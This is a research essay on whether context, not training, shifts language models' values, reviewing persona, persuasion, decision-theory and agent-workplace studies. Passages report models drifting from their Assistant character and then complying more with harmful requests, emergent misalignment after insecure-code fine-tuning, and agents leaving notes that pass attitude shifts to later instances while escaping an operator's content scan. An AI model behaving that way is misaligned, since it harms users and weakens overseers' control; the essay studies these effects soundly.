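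Variation across contexts is not enough to establish the account, because the weights determine which stance appears in which context, and people who are stern at work and gentle at home still have values. Defenders of the account have to show that a model's stance still varies when the relevant facts, including the role the model is supposed to fill, are the same. They can cite research, reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the models were questioned.

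The remaining account treats trained preferences as a fixed component that conditioning does not touch. Standard decision theory has this division built in:

worth of an action = Σ p(s | c) × u(outcome of the action in s), summed over states of the world s

The context c affects the probabilities but not the utility u. An agent with a fixed u also has a reason to keep it, because acting on a different one would usually lead to outcomes it now ranks lower. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some support by finding that larger models' preferences fit the expected-utility formula more closely, even when the models have to infer the probabilities themselves.

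But the formula describes an ideal agent, and nothing in a transformer restricts context to changing only the probabilities. Evidence from inside the network is also open to interpretation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on the Assistant's choices could also predict those of an evil persona with broadly opposite preferences. The two personas seem to share a way of representing preferences, but they can still prefer different things.

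### What each account predicts

If a model's choices shift after it reads a persuasive text, deleting the whole text must restore the original probabilities whether its beliefs or its values changed, because the weights are the same. Experimenters learn more by deleting part of the text, or by replacing it with neutral text.

| Account | Part of the text removed or replaced | Probabilities stipulated | Stakes varied |
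|---|---|---|---|
| Moral views are beliefs | The shift depends on the argument, whoever makes it | A shift from a moral argument remains, one from a factual argument disappears | One threshold for acting, which moves with confidence in the moral claim |
| Context selects a persona | The shift depends on the voice, even without the argument | The shift remains, including on subjects the text never mentioned | A mixture of the personas' fixed thresholds |
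| No values apart from context | Different neutral texts give different rankings | The shift remains, and varies with the setting of the question | Trade-offs in one context do not carry over to another |
| Trained preferences are fixed | All neutral texts give the same ranking | The shift disappears | The threshold stays where it was |

To separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its voice, an experimenter could write a case against factory farming in the voice of a character who mocks every kind of regulation. If moral views are beliefs, the model should become more concerned about farm animals but not change its mind about building codes. If the context selects a persona, the model should also turn against building codes. In practice, arguments and voices are hard to separate, because an argument is evidence of who is speaking. When Geng and colleagues tried something similar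 with political books, Grok's answers shifted whether it read only the relevant sentences or only the rest of the book.

Varying the stakes can also separate the same two accounts. If acting has a cost of 4, an agent acts when the probability of the benefit exceeds 4 divided by the size of the benefit. The threshold is 0.4 for a benefit of 10 and about 0.13 for a benefit of 30. Suppose the text has half persuaded the model. If a moral belief has changed, the model's probability that animal suffering matters might be 0.4, which gives an expected benefit of 20 and a threshold of 0.2. If the model is instead equally likely to answer as either of two personas, one with each of the original thresholds, it should act half the time when the probability of the benefit is between about 0.13 and 0.4.

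| Stipulated probability of success | Half-persuaded moral belief | Two equally likely personas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Never acts | Never acts |
| 0.15 | Never acts | Acts half the time |
| 0.30 | Always acts | Acts half the time |
| 0.50 | Always acts | Always acts |

Real choices are noisy, which would blur both patterns. The model would also have to answer without reasoning in writing first. Otherwise, it might reach one moral conclusion in some runs and the other in the rest, and the average would look like a mixture of personas.

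### What the tests take for granted

A stipulated probability is useful only if the model accepts it, and the model's preferences may keep it from doing so. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin. The user would ask for help with an easy probability problem if it landed heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the version of the model from before assistant training usually gave each side about 50%. The skew toward "heads" may reflect how the model expects such a text to continue rather than what it believes about coins. Either way, an experimenter who stipulates a probability should check whether the model is using it.

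When the experimenter sets the payoffs, bets are good for measuring a model's beliefs but don't reveal its own values. Smolin and Wilder told models how many points a bet would win or lose, so a model that followed the instructions was applying the experimenter's ranking of outcomes. To measure the model's values, the experimenter has to set the probabilities and let the model decide how much each outcome is worth.

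The simplest way to separate values from beliefs is to remove uncertainty. The proof in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) first identifies utilities from choices between options that give the same result in every state, so beliefs don't affect the choice. It then identifies beliefs from choices between options whose results vary by state. This assumes that a result is worth the same in every state, which was false for Mr. Smith. *State-Dependent Utilities* avoids the assumption by using hypothetical options in which a separate random experiment determines both the prize and the state. For example, a die roll might decide whether Mrs. Smith lives and how much money her husband receives.

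Nobody can offer Mr. Smith that choice in reality, which fits Baccelli's argument that a complete solution has to use preferences beyond actual choices. An experimenter can easily describe the choice to a language model, but then has to assume that the model's hypothetical answers match its conduct. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) gives a reason for caution, since two models said they put certain values first but favoured others when choosing in scenarios.

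All these tests also assume that the context has not changed how the model turns beliefs and values into a choice. If a long text causes more lapses like the blocked moves in the maze that Okcu and colleagues described, a model's choices can shift while its beliefs and values stay the same. Experimenters can check for this by adding choices with an obvious answer, such as whether to save five people or those same five and one more. If the model starts getting those wrong after reading the text, its other choices are poor evidence that its values have changed.

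## Experiments on whether context changes values

Most experiments on models' values ask a model what it values, or which of two described outcomes it prefers. Some have it make choices in a game or a task. Few tell the model which facts to assume, vary the stakes or remove part of the context, and very few check whether a change lasts into a new session.

Context can give a model a different character. Base models have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) showed that a few examples in the context can make such a model behave like an assistant. The persona account explains this well, because ordinary text contains many helpful characters and the examples indicate which kind to predict. The result is weaker evidence that context can change values, because a model with almost any values could give a clear, polite answer to a question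 about cooking.

### Questionnaires after unrelated conversations

If a model's trained preferences are fixed, it should rank its values in the same order after any neutral text. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 21 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Each model first chatted about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a copy of itself that played a human user. After three messages, the researchers gave it an item from a standard 40-item psychology questionnaire, which scores ten values such as tradition, power and benevolence. They asked each item in a separate copy of the conversation, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

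The researchers then compared how each model ranked the ten values after different topics. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and 0.17 for the version without chat training. Every tuned model ranked the values more consistently than its base version. Training a model as an assistant therefore seems to make its stated values more stable, though chess and jokes still changed them in most of these models.

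Some of that movement may be random. Kovač and colleagues repeated the procedure 50 times, calculated a correlation for each repetition, and averaged the correlations. If half of the variation in a model's scores is stable and half is chance, the correlation between topics will be about 0.5 even if the topic has no effect. Averaging the scores over all 50 repetitions before calculating the correlation would raise it to 0.98.

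The researchers also told models to play one of 60 characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth or one of 50 real people. They tested whether the characters kept the same ranking on values such as tradition after conversations on different topics. The highest correlations were 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, and stability fell as conversations grew longer. A conversation about chess gives a model playing Gandalf no new evidence about Gandalf and no new instruction, so neither can justify these changes.

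Stable answers to a questionnaire would also be weak evidence about whether context changes a model's values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites recent work in which different models stated nearly identical values, far more alike than people's, but often behaved in ways that didn't match them.

### How coherent models' preferences are

*Utility Engineering* asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It presented each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility to every outcome. In its formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

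Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Preferences that fit the formula closely are coherent, meaning that they reflect one underlying order. Larger models' preferences fit it better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%.

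However, a consistent order can come from something other than values. For example, a model that settled every tie alphabetically would never produce a cycle. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o ranks lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries on scales with and without a neutral midpoint for valuing all lives equally. A hierarchy of countries appeared when there was no midpoint. Forced choice can reveal a slight but real preference, but it can also produce a ranking when the model is indifferent.

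Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They varied one relevant property of 100 of the outcomes to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared each version 20 times with each of 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A improves. The table gives the share of seven-version sequences in which this rate never fell.

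| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since 26% of sequences would fail if each of the six steps had a 5% chance of a small dip. However, a model that always chose the fixed alternative would pass, because its sequence would be flat. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also used other measures of trend. Their result still weakens the claim that coherence simply grows with size, since the middle model did best. But it covers only one family of models, and *AI Revealed Preferences* again found a link between capability and coherence, using new sets of choices and revealed rather than stated preferences.

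The gain from reasoning is more relevant to revision without weight changes. Writing out some thoughts first changed which outcomes these models chose, usually making their choices more consistent. This may be the same process by which a scratchpad improves factual answers. The model would be working out what its existing preferences imply, which does not require a new preference.

A model may also have a coherent preference ranking that does not guide its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models in four subject areas. On average, these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and its title calls the result a "utility-behavior gap".

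The main limitation for studying context is that coherent preferences within one kind of prompt are compatible with all four accounts of what context changes. A model playing an assistant and the same model playing a villain could each have perfectly consistent preferences that disagree about everything. A more useful experiment would fit utilities in a fresh conversation, fit them again after a debate or a long book, and compare the two rankings.

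### Moral argument

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) tested the effect of argument more directly, using 100 dilemmas in which neither of two actions was clearly right. One model chose an action, another argued for the alternative in a four-turn conversation, and the first then chose again with the conversation still in its context. Of the eight models tested, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed theirs less often. Longer conversations increased the effect only slightly.

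Arguments hardly changed choices in scenarios with a clear answer. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the probability of Haiku choosing a given action moved by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 in clear ones. This difference could arise even if the model has no special resistance to changing its firm principles, because the same change in log odds moves a probability less when it starts near 100%. For example, an argument that lowers the log odds of the original choice by 2 reduces a probability of 73% to 27%, a change of 46 points, but reduces a probability of 99% only to 93%, a change of 6 points.

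Okcu and colleagues found the same pattern when they edited an agent's written reasoning to favour its second-choice action. The agent switched to that action every time if the probability of its original choice was still below 70%, but only 62.5% of the time if that probability had reached 95%. The edit gave the agent no new goal, so a choice can be easy to overturn even when the agent's values haven't changed.

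In another experiment, Huang and colleagues told models to adopt utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics, and then gave them a questionnaire about moral foundations. GPT-4o's answers changed considerably, especially under utilitarianism, while Claude 3 Haiku's changed little. Haiku was one of the hardest models to move on the questionnaire, although it was the easiest to argue out of a decision, so either measure alone would have given a misleading picture of how firm its values were.

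Neither experiment separates a revised moral belief from deference or a change of role. The persuader's words were still in the model's context when it chose again, and the researchers didn't repeat the choice with the arguments removed and the tone kept. Geng and colleagues told some persuaders to argue about a moral problem using only information, and others to appeal to their opponent's values. A model persuaded by information alone may have revised only its beliefs about the facts, not its moral beliefs.

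A prompt can also shift moral choices without arguing for anything. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models dilemmas with the two usual options plus a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. All 12 chose the compromise or the reframing less often under a neutral prompt than under the original prompt, which asked them to consider ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution. All 12 also chose these options more often when the prompt stressed conflict resolution than when it was neutral. A user who asks for conflict resolution has told the model what they want, and the model can act on that without changing its own ranking of values.

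### Choices against a predictor or a copy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take one or both of two boxes, and a reliable predictor has already guessed its choice. One box holds $1,000. The other holds a large prize if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot affect their contents. Evidential decision theory usually recommends taking only the second, because that choice is evidence that the prize is there. Two agents who agree on the facts and want only money can still choose differently. So if a context changes a model's choice, it may have changed the model's decision theory without changing its values.

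Write M for the prize and p for the predictor's accuracy. On the evidential view, taking one box is worth p × M on average, and taking both is worth 1,000 + (1 − p) × M. One box is better if

p > 1/2 + 500/M

With a prize of $1 million, an accuracy just above 50% is enough. With a prize of $1,001, it has to exceed 99.95%.

An informal test posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, gave seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, Newcomb's problem with two different prizes. All seven took one box when the prize was $1 million. When it was $1,001, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two. The post suggests that the models that switched were not reasoning from principle. But DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, at which one box is worth about $991 and two are worth about $1,010, so an evidential reasoner who wanted money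 should switch. Grok 4 did the same calculation and still took one box. It may have been following some other principle, or staying consistent with its answer earlier in the conversation.

This experiment varied the stakes, and no one argued with the models about Newcomb's problem. The post's closest example of changing a model's mind through argument is an anecdote about the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how likely someone who has lost her memory should think it is that a coin landed heads. Claude sometimes changed its belief about this probability after reading a series of essays and working through the reasoning with the user, but with only 55% confidence.

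A benchmark called DTBench offers a better way to test whether argument changes a model's attitudes to decision theory. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 questions about Newcomb-like problems with correct answers and 130 more about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of the questions, and colleagues had found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to take one box. Researchers could ask the attitude questions before and after presenting a case for causal decision theory, and use the other questions to check that the model still understood the problems.

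In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of information in a related problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten choices from each model at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials, and not at all at 100%.

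Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A model might treat a similarity of s as the chance that its opponent makes the same choice. If it assumes that the opponent otherwise defects, cooperating earns 3s points on average and defecting earns 1, so it should cooperate when s is above 33%. If it assumes that the opponent otherwise does the opposite, defecting earns s + 5(1 − s) on average, and the threshold rises to 71%. The same goal of earning points can therefore lead to different choices, depending on what the model believes about its opponent. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, but the first was much more common.

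The models' written reasoning also suggests that they had not become more generous. A judge model found that the reasoning showed concern for the player's own score in all settings and hardly ever appealed to the common good. The argument that similar players choose alike became more frequent as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. These reasons fit the models' behavior, though written reasons can differ from real causes. The new beliefs may not have been warranted, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

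### Drift away from the Assistant

A model can also leave its trained character without anyone arguing for a different one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and jester, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal answers. This difference is a direction in the network that measures how much the model resembles its usual Assistant.

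In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. All three models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

The measurements suggest that a model's position along the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, rather than building up gradually as the word "drift" implies. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer lay, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. That message itself grows out of the conversation, however. If the latest message does matter most, a practical coding question should bring the model most of the way back, even with the whole emotional exchange still in its context, whereas a settled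 change of values would be harder to reverse.

A model's position on the axis does affect its behavior. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant therefore measures how far a model has moved away from that character, but doesn't show which character has replaced it.

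The researchers also intervened directly, using a method they call activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation, they replace h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position they allow. With τ = 3, an activation at position 1 moves up to 3, and one at position 4 stays where it is. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The change in character was evidently part of the cause of the harmful answers.

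Narrow examples can bring about a similar change. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported that narrow examples of bad conduct in the context also worsened behaviour more broadly, even though the weights stayed fixed. The persona account predicts both results, but only the change from fine-tuning carries over into new conversations.

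### Tedious work and notes to later instances

Notes can put such influences back into the context of a new session. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment led by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University. The news site ThePrint dates the experiment to May 2026. Hall's team ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, an agent summarised a technical document as one of four workers. For half of the agents, a manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. For the rest, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. The team also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced.

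The agents then rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those given the tedious work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and shifted most towards agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, at 2 to 5% of the scale, or about 0.1 to 0.3 points. Sonnet shifted most, by 0.6 standard deviations. If one picked a Sonnet session of each kind at random, the one with tedious work would show less faith in the system about 66% of the time. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not.

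The shifts in the agents' attitudes could reflect beliefs, values or the voice of a character, since a statement that society needs restructuring mixes facts with ideals. The results for pay count against a simple change of belief. Some agents learned that a coin toss had decided who earned more, which is clearer evidence of an unfair system than a manager who keeps rejecting work, yet pay had no large effect on attitudes. Perhaps a long, frustrating exchange resembles the stories that discontented workers tell, and the models continued in that voice. The sessions with repeated rejections also had more turns, so a control with the same number of rounds of useful feedback would separate the effect of tedium from the effect of length.

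In a smaller follow-up, which Hall calls preliminary, agents wrote a short note for a future instance that would work in a different setting. New agents read the notes and then did the easy version of the job. Those with notes from tedious sessions again expressed more discontent, although their own manager had treated their work fairly. The change in stated attitudes carried over to a new session through the notes, while the weights stayed fixed. The team did not measure whether this change affected the agents' work, and some agents wrote as if they knew they were in an experiment.

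In one note, Gemini advised its reader to "guard your internal state against the frustration of being unheard". The notes mostly described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. An operator searching them for political content would find little to delete, even though the notes changed how later agents answered a political survey.
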